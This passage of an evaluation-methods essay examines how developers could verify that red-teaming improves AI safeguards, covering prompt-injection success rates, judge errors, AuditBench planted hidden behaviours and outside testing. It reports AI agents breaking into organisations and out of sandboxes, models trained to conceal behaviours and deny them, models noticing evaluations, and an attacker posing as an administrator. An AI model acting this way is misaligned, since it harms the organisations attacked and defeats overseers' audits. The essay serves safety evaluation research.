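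Monitoring can catch misuse that looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. In September 2026, Anthropic described an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. In November, Anthropic launched a system that looks for patterns of misuse across many requests and alerts the customer's security team, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The system can also detect agents that exceed their users' intentions, which an attacker like GPT-Red does not test for. Customers pay to store the data, and their staff must investigate the alerts. Whether monitoring is good value depends on how many alerts are false and whether staff can act before the damage is done.

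Limiting what an agent may do is often the cheapest option. Suppose an agent obeys 4% of planted instructions, and its permissions allow serious damage in half of its tasks. Each attack then has a 2% chance of doing serious damage. The developer can cut this to 1% by halving either number. Halving the 4% might take another round of training, while halving the share of dangerous tasks might only require changing settings, such as making a person approve payments and deletions. Limiting permissions also works against attacks nobody has thought of. But it makes the agent less useful, and people who have to approve too many actions may stop reading them.

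GPT-Red changed the prices on the vending machine in OpenAI's office by posing as a trusted administrator. A simple software check of the sender's account before each price change would have blocked any such message, however convincing. Training the machine's model to recognise these messages would cost more, and the model would still miss some.

Some serious failures have little to do with clever attacks. Anthropic attributes its models' break-ins at outside organisations to poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The three break-ins it reported in July 2026 began with a configuration error in a test environment that another company ran. Checking that environment properly would have cost far less than training an attacker model.

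Safeguards also have to be switched on to work. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes conversations that took place without the protection Anvil is meant to test. Most of them may have been harmless, but a stronger classifier would have made no difference to any of them.

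## How an improvement can be verified

Spending on safeguards pays off only if they work better afterwards, and a lower attack success rate does not by itself prove that they do. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeds against GPT-5.6 in about 3.8% of attempts with indirect injections and in 0.05% with direct ones. What those rates mean for a user's protection depends on how often an attacker can try, how reliably the judge counted successes, and which attacks were not tried.

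### Repeated attempts

If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 3.8%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, and 18 tries are enough for an even chance. When *p* is 0.05%, 1,000 tries give a 39% chance, and an even chance takes about 1,390 tries. At $0.08 a request, those 1,390 tries would cost about $110.

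Real scenarios vary in difficulty, which changes the result a good deal. The table shows the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds at least once, for three hypothetical models that all fail on 3.8% of single attempts.

| How often attacks succeed | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% in every scenario | 32% | 98% |
| 7.5% in half of the scenarios, 0.1% in the other half | 28% | 55% |
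| 38% in a tenth of the scenarios, never in the rest | 10% | 10% |

Unequal difficulty lowers these shares because the attacker wastes attempts on scenarios that are already broken or very hard to break. This doesn't necessarily make the model safer. In the last row, an attacker who knows which tenth of the scenarios to choose will succeed within five attempts 91% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra's failures in the outside test by Yin and colleagues were similarly concentrated.

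Attempts within a scenario also aren't independent. If 100 attempts are really ten ideas in ten nearly identical versions each, and each attempt has a 3.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is closer to 32% than to 98%. Learning, by contrast, raises the chance. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.05% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to add another 0.05 percentage points. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then about 92%, compared with 5% without learning.

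Developers can avoid all these assumptions by publishing the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. Wallace and colleagues plot such a curve for an attacker with no special training, but their main result for GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts.

### When no attack succeeds

A test in which every attack fails still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. The usual way to find the upper limit is to ask how high the true rate could be before a perfect record became implausible. If 5% is the threshold for "implausible", the limit is the *p* for which

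(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

and for large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*. After 300 failed attacks, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 failures in a row.

The same rule applies to hours of testing. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that red-teamers had spent over 1,700 hours testing an improved set of classifiers, Constitutional Classifiers++, without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour of testing is equally likely to produce a universal jailbreak, the upper limit is about one per 570 hours, or 18 in 10,000 hours. That is a good result for a testing programme, but users of a popular model could spend 10,000 hours attempting jailbreaks quite quickly.

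The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Yin and colleagues' first attackers never beat GPT-5.6 Luna. If no attack succeeded in any of their benchmark's 560 cases, the upper limit would be about 0.5% of cases. Their better-trained attacker then succeeded in 93.8%. The calculation would have been correct for the first attackers, but running them for longer would not have made it a useful forecast for the better-trained one.

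### Mistakes by the judge

Judges' errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 50 of 100,000 attacks succeed, a rate of 0.05%. A judge that mistakes one in 1,000 failed attacks for a success adds about 100 false successes, which raises the measured rate to 0.15%, three times the true rate. If 40% of the attacks succeeded against a weaker model, the same judge would add only about 60 false successes to 40,000 real ones.

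People often recheck the successes because there are few of them. OpenAI did this with the single success recorded in its replay of human attacks on GPT-5.6. But rechecking only the successes can lower the measured success rate, never raise it. Someone also has to read a random sample of the apparent failures to estimate how many successes the judge overlooked. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether anyone did this.

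Faults in the test itself can be hard to see. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that the developers of *ScienceAgentBench*, a collection of scientific tasks for AI agents, confirmed 12 defects after language models audited it. Some defects made a task impossible, and others made the grader reject correct solutions. A red-teaming test with the first kind of defect would overstate the defender's performance, because a planted instruction that no agent could carry out will always look like a successful defence.

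A model's answers can vary between runs, so even a perfect judge can reach different verdicts on the same model. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that rerunning one model on the same mathematics questions changed whether its answer was correct on 8% of them, even with the randomness setting at zero. The study also found that a program for classifying agents' behaviour could not represent one kind of behaviour, which made up between 10% and 85% of the events it should have classified. More reruns would reduce the error from varying answers, but would not fix the classifier's omission.

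The definition of success can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. For Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic counted a universal jailbreak only if it got answers to all eight target questions, in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Anthropic could therefore still have reported no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing if a template had worked perfectly on seven questions. The strict definition suits a claim about universal jailbreaks, but assessing how much dangerous information got out also requires the partial results.

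### The nine discounted successes

A strict definition of success can greatly change a result, as it did in Anthropic's cybersecurity comparison. Outside experts succeeded in 11 of 22 combinations, but Anthropic disallowed nine of those successes because the experts had used a less protected helper model, which left two. This is defensible because the test was meant to measure the safeguards on one model, and Anvil met the same rule in all 24 combinations.

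But the experts might also have achieved the nine discounted successes without a helper. Once they had completed a task with one, they had little reason to try again without, especially if they learned of the rule only afterwards. Under the strict rule, they might have succeeded in as few as two of the 22 combinations (9%) or as many as 11 (50%). Anvil's success rate was therefore somewhere between twice and 11 times theirs.

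Anthropic could have learned more by running the helper alone on the same nine tasks. If the helper finished a task without the protected model, the experts' success on that task would not be evidence about the safeguards. If it succeeded only with the protected model's help, that model must have contributed something dangerous, and the success should count in a second, looser score.

### Replays, adaptive attacks and live traffic

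To check the improvement in its classifiers against leaks of hidden reasoning, Anthropic used test problems in mathematics, science and programming. Researchers graded how complete the leaked reasoning was and counted it as a leak only if the grade exceeded a threshold they had set beforehand.

In a replay of recorded attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Anvil, which adapts its attacks, needed about three times as many requests on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. In live traffic, the success rate of extraction attempts fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1.

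Each check covers a weakness of the others. Replays take few resources and are identical every time, so they suit a quick comparison of two versions, but a classifier can pass them by learning to recognise old attacks. That would be the likely explanation if only the replay score had improved. The improvement against Anvil's adaptive attacks rules it out, because Anvil searches for new ways past each version. Anvil may still attack differently from real users, so live traffic is used to check whether the improvement extends to them.

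All three improved, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the evidence that they agree is incomplete, because only Fable 5.1 has both an adaptive and a live result. Opus 5.5 has no live figure, and Opus 5 has no adaptive one. 智东西 reports that Anthropic sees a correlation between better results against Anvil and fewer leaks in real use, but there are too few models to predict the next classifier's effect from it.

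Interpreting the zero success rate for Fable 5.1 requires knowing how many attempts Anthropic recorded after the change. If it recorded 30, the true rate could still be almost 10%, while with 3,000 the upper limit would be 0.1%.

A live rate also covers only the attempts that somebody noticed. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe another safeguard at Anthropic, in which Claude judges each conversation for misuse immediately after replying. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier can miss misuse too, and conversations that both missed don't lower the 78%. Since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found. Earlier live rates must therefore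 have left out some misuse, which may well have been the most skilful.

Anthropic does not credit Anvil with the whole improvement, because it also strengthened other defences in the same period. In October it announced new measures against the extraction of reasoning, which rivals can use to train their own models. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that these measures had reduced suspected extraction by up to 99%. Attackers may also have moved to other models or lost their accounts, which would change the live rate even if the classifier had stayed the same.

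Anthropic could measure the classifier's effect by using the new version on a random half of accounts for a few weeks and keeping every other defence the same for both halves. To measure Anvil's contribution, it would also have to compare that classifier with one that its researchers had improved without Anvil over the same period and with the same budget.

### Tests with planted flaws

None of these checks shows how many weaknesses an attacker missed. Capture-recapture can estimate the number, but only with doubtful assumptions. Testers can avoid this problem by planting weaknesses in a system themselves, so that they know the total. An auditor who has not been told about the weaknesses then searches for them, and the score is the share that the auditor finds.

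In 2025 Anthropic researchers built AI agents that investigate other models for hidden goals and behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out in *AuditBench* (2026) that only a handful of models were then suitable for testing these agents, too few for general conclusions. They therefore made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit it.

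The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model, then submitted ten guesses about the behaviour, and passed if any was right. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which a second model wrote many different texts for the target to continue. The test is generous because wrong guesses are not penalised, whereas a developer would have to investigate all ten.

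The score depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs. The tool helped much less on models that had learned it from example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when the researchers had also used the stronger of two methods to train the model against confessing. The share of flaws found in such a test therefore depends on both the auditor and the planted flaws, and can't be carried over to the natural weaknesses of a commercial model.

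The training against confession also raises a concern about GPT-Red. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated red-teamer to provoke confessions, then trained the models on corrected versions of those conversations. The models confessed far less often afterwards but still had the hidden behaviour. Training on what an attacker finds can thus make a flaw harder to see without removing it. A developer who uses the same attacker for training and testing would have trouble telling whether the flaw had been removed or only hidden.

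Auditors with different tools also detect different behaviours. When the agent could read transcripts from Petri, the auditing tool that Chen and colleagues used to check their repairs, it did slightly worse overall, at 30.9%. It recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri, but recognised a hidden concern with animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 without it. Petri used its standard starting instructions, which mostly concern sabotage, so instructions written for the behaviour being investigated would probably work better.

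A planted flaw must also actually be present in the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them to test a new auditing method. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only seven passed. The new method worked on all seven, but it might have done worse on the other six, where the behaviour was fainter. If six of the 13 models lack the flaw, an auditor that finds five flaws would score 38%, even though it found 71% of the real ones. The main AuditBench results may not have this problem, because they came from 56 larger models that showed their planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

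The best procedure comes from medicine. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) planted flaws in programs that predict patients' risk of death or dependency, for example by reversing the effect of age, and had a language model look for them by querying the programs. The study fixed the judging rules before building the programs, sealed the list of flaws, and froze the auditor's replies before anyone judged them, so nobody could adjust the rules to suit the answers. The auditor found one flaw in all three runs even though it changed the prediction for only 1% of patients. A simple script found it too, which shows why an AI auditor should be compared with a cheaper method.

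Models can also be tested on known real flaws instead of planted ones. Anthropic gave Claude the code of four programs from before 21 known logic errors were fixed, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Without hints, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21. When the researchers told it which rule the program was supposed to obey, it found 20. Most of the difficulty was evidently in working out what to look for, which people do for GPT-Red when they set its goals.

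The study also tested whether the models had memorised the answers. When asked about the bugs without seeing the code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that had been public since 2024 or earlier. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs overall, but only five of the nine that no model could recall. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the older bugs may also have been easier to find. The models also found 316 bugs outside the answer key, 127 of which Anthropic was still reporting to the maintainers. A list of known flaws can therefore be used to measure what an auditor misses, but not to reliably estimate how many of its other findings are false.

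Wallace and colleagues report no planted-flaw test for GPT-Red, and 智东西 mentions none for Anvil. OpenAI could run one by training a copy of a model to obey one unusual kind of planted instruction, without telling the GPT-Red team which kind. If GPT-Red missed most flaws planted this way, its low success rate against GPT-5.6 would be much weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 resists attacks.

### What a sufficient test would include

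To show that training on automated attacks made a model safer, a developer has to run the same test on two versions of the model that differ only in that training. Mythos 5 misused things outside its sandbox in 25.8% of scenarios in Anthropic's Siren test and in 39% in a later test, which Help Net Security describes in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That difference of about 13 percentage points is larger than many of the improvements developers report.

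An outside body would then attack both versions without knowing which was which. It would use automated attackers that were not used in the training, including some built on other companies' models, and let them adapt to each version separately. It would also recruit people who had never attacked either version and assign them to versions at random. People and automated attackers would get the same information, including any classifier scores, and the same number of attempts. Since a fixed number of attempts favours whichever group puts more work into each one, the report should also compare people and automated attackers at equal cost.

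The test should also include GPT-Red, for comparison. Suppose GPT-Red's success rate falls from 20% against the version without the training to 2% against the version with it, while the new attackers' rate falls only from 20% to 15%. Most of the gain would then be specific to GPT-Red, although the smaller gain against the new attackers would still be real.

Testers need more attempts to detect a smaller effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2%, they need about 1,140 independent attempts on each version. For a fall from 0.05% to 0.025%, they need about 94,000. Attempts in the same scenario are not independent, so testers need more than these figures in practice, and adding scenarios is usually better than adding attempts to existing ones.

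The same test should also measure over-refusal. Half of the scenarios could contain legitimate instructions that the user wants the agent to carry out. Robustness and over-refusal both need to be measured because classifiers can block fewer requests just by becoming more lenient. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. If so, the classifiers have become more accurate, but the article gives no figure for robustness. For Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic published both a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic and the results of the 1,700 hours of attacks.

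Test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The problem affects a comparison between two versions less than it affects a single failure rate, provided both versions are equally suspicious. Testers can check this by comparing how often each version mentions being tested.

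Parts of this test already exist, though nobody has put them together.

| Part of the test | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| New automated attackers | Yin and colleagues' attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6 | The same attacks on a control version |
| New human attempts | Private testing of GPT-5.6 by four organisations; expert attacks on Anthropic's safeguards | Equal access and budgets, with full results |
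| Control version | OpenAI's comparison of three attackers on a small model | A larger model trained with and without GPT-Red's attacks |
| Over-refusal | Anthropic's refusal rate on live traffic; OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 lost no normal capability | Scores for GPT-5.6 in the scenarios used for the attacks |
| Outside publication | Academic studies of released models | A report by an outside body on both versions |

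The control version would be the most informative addition, even if OpenAI started with a small model, as long as attackers from other companies took part.

### What outside evaluators can do now

Most safety testing still takes place inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, but outsiders do get access to more than the public product. Anthropic has given the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, prototypes of safeguards before putting them into use, along with versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Government testers can then measure what a classifier adds by attacking the same model with and without it. The UK institute, Frontier Design and the non-profit evaluator METR all tested the model behind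 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026.

Outside access became more restricted after the summer's break-ins. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations and resumed them on 31 August. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that organisations testing models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards must now keep them in isolated systems with no internet access by default, check those systems first, and watch the models throughout. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that testers must establish whether each task is possible, and let the model search the sandbox for flaws under close supervision before the real test. These conditions are sensible, since the break-ins began in an outside company's test environment, but they raise the cost of taking part, which will be hardest on small research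 groups.

Independent researchers without such agreements can attack the released products, as Yin and colleagues did. Anthropic also accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that connects companies with security researchers. These routes bring in new attackers, but they don't provide a control. An outside body can recruit people, build its own attackers and, if the developer allows it, switch off a classifier. However, only OpenAI can supply a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, which the most important comparison needs.
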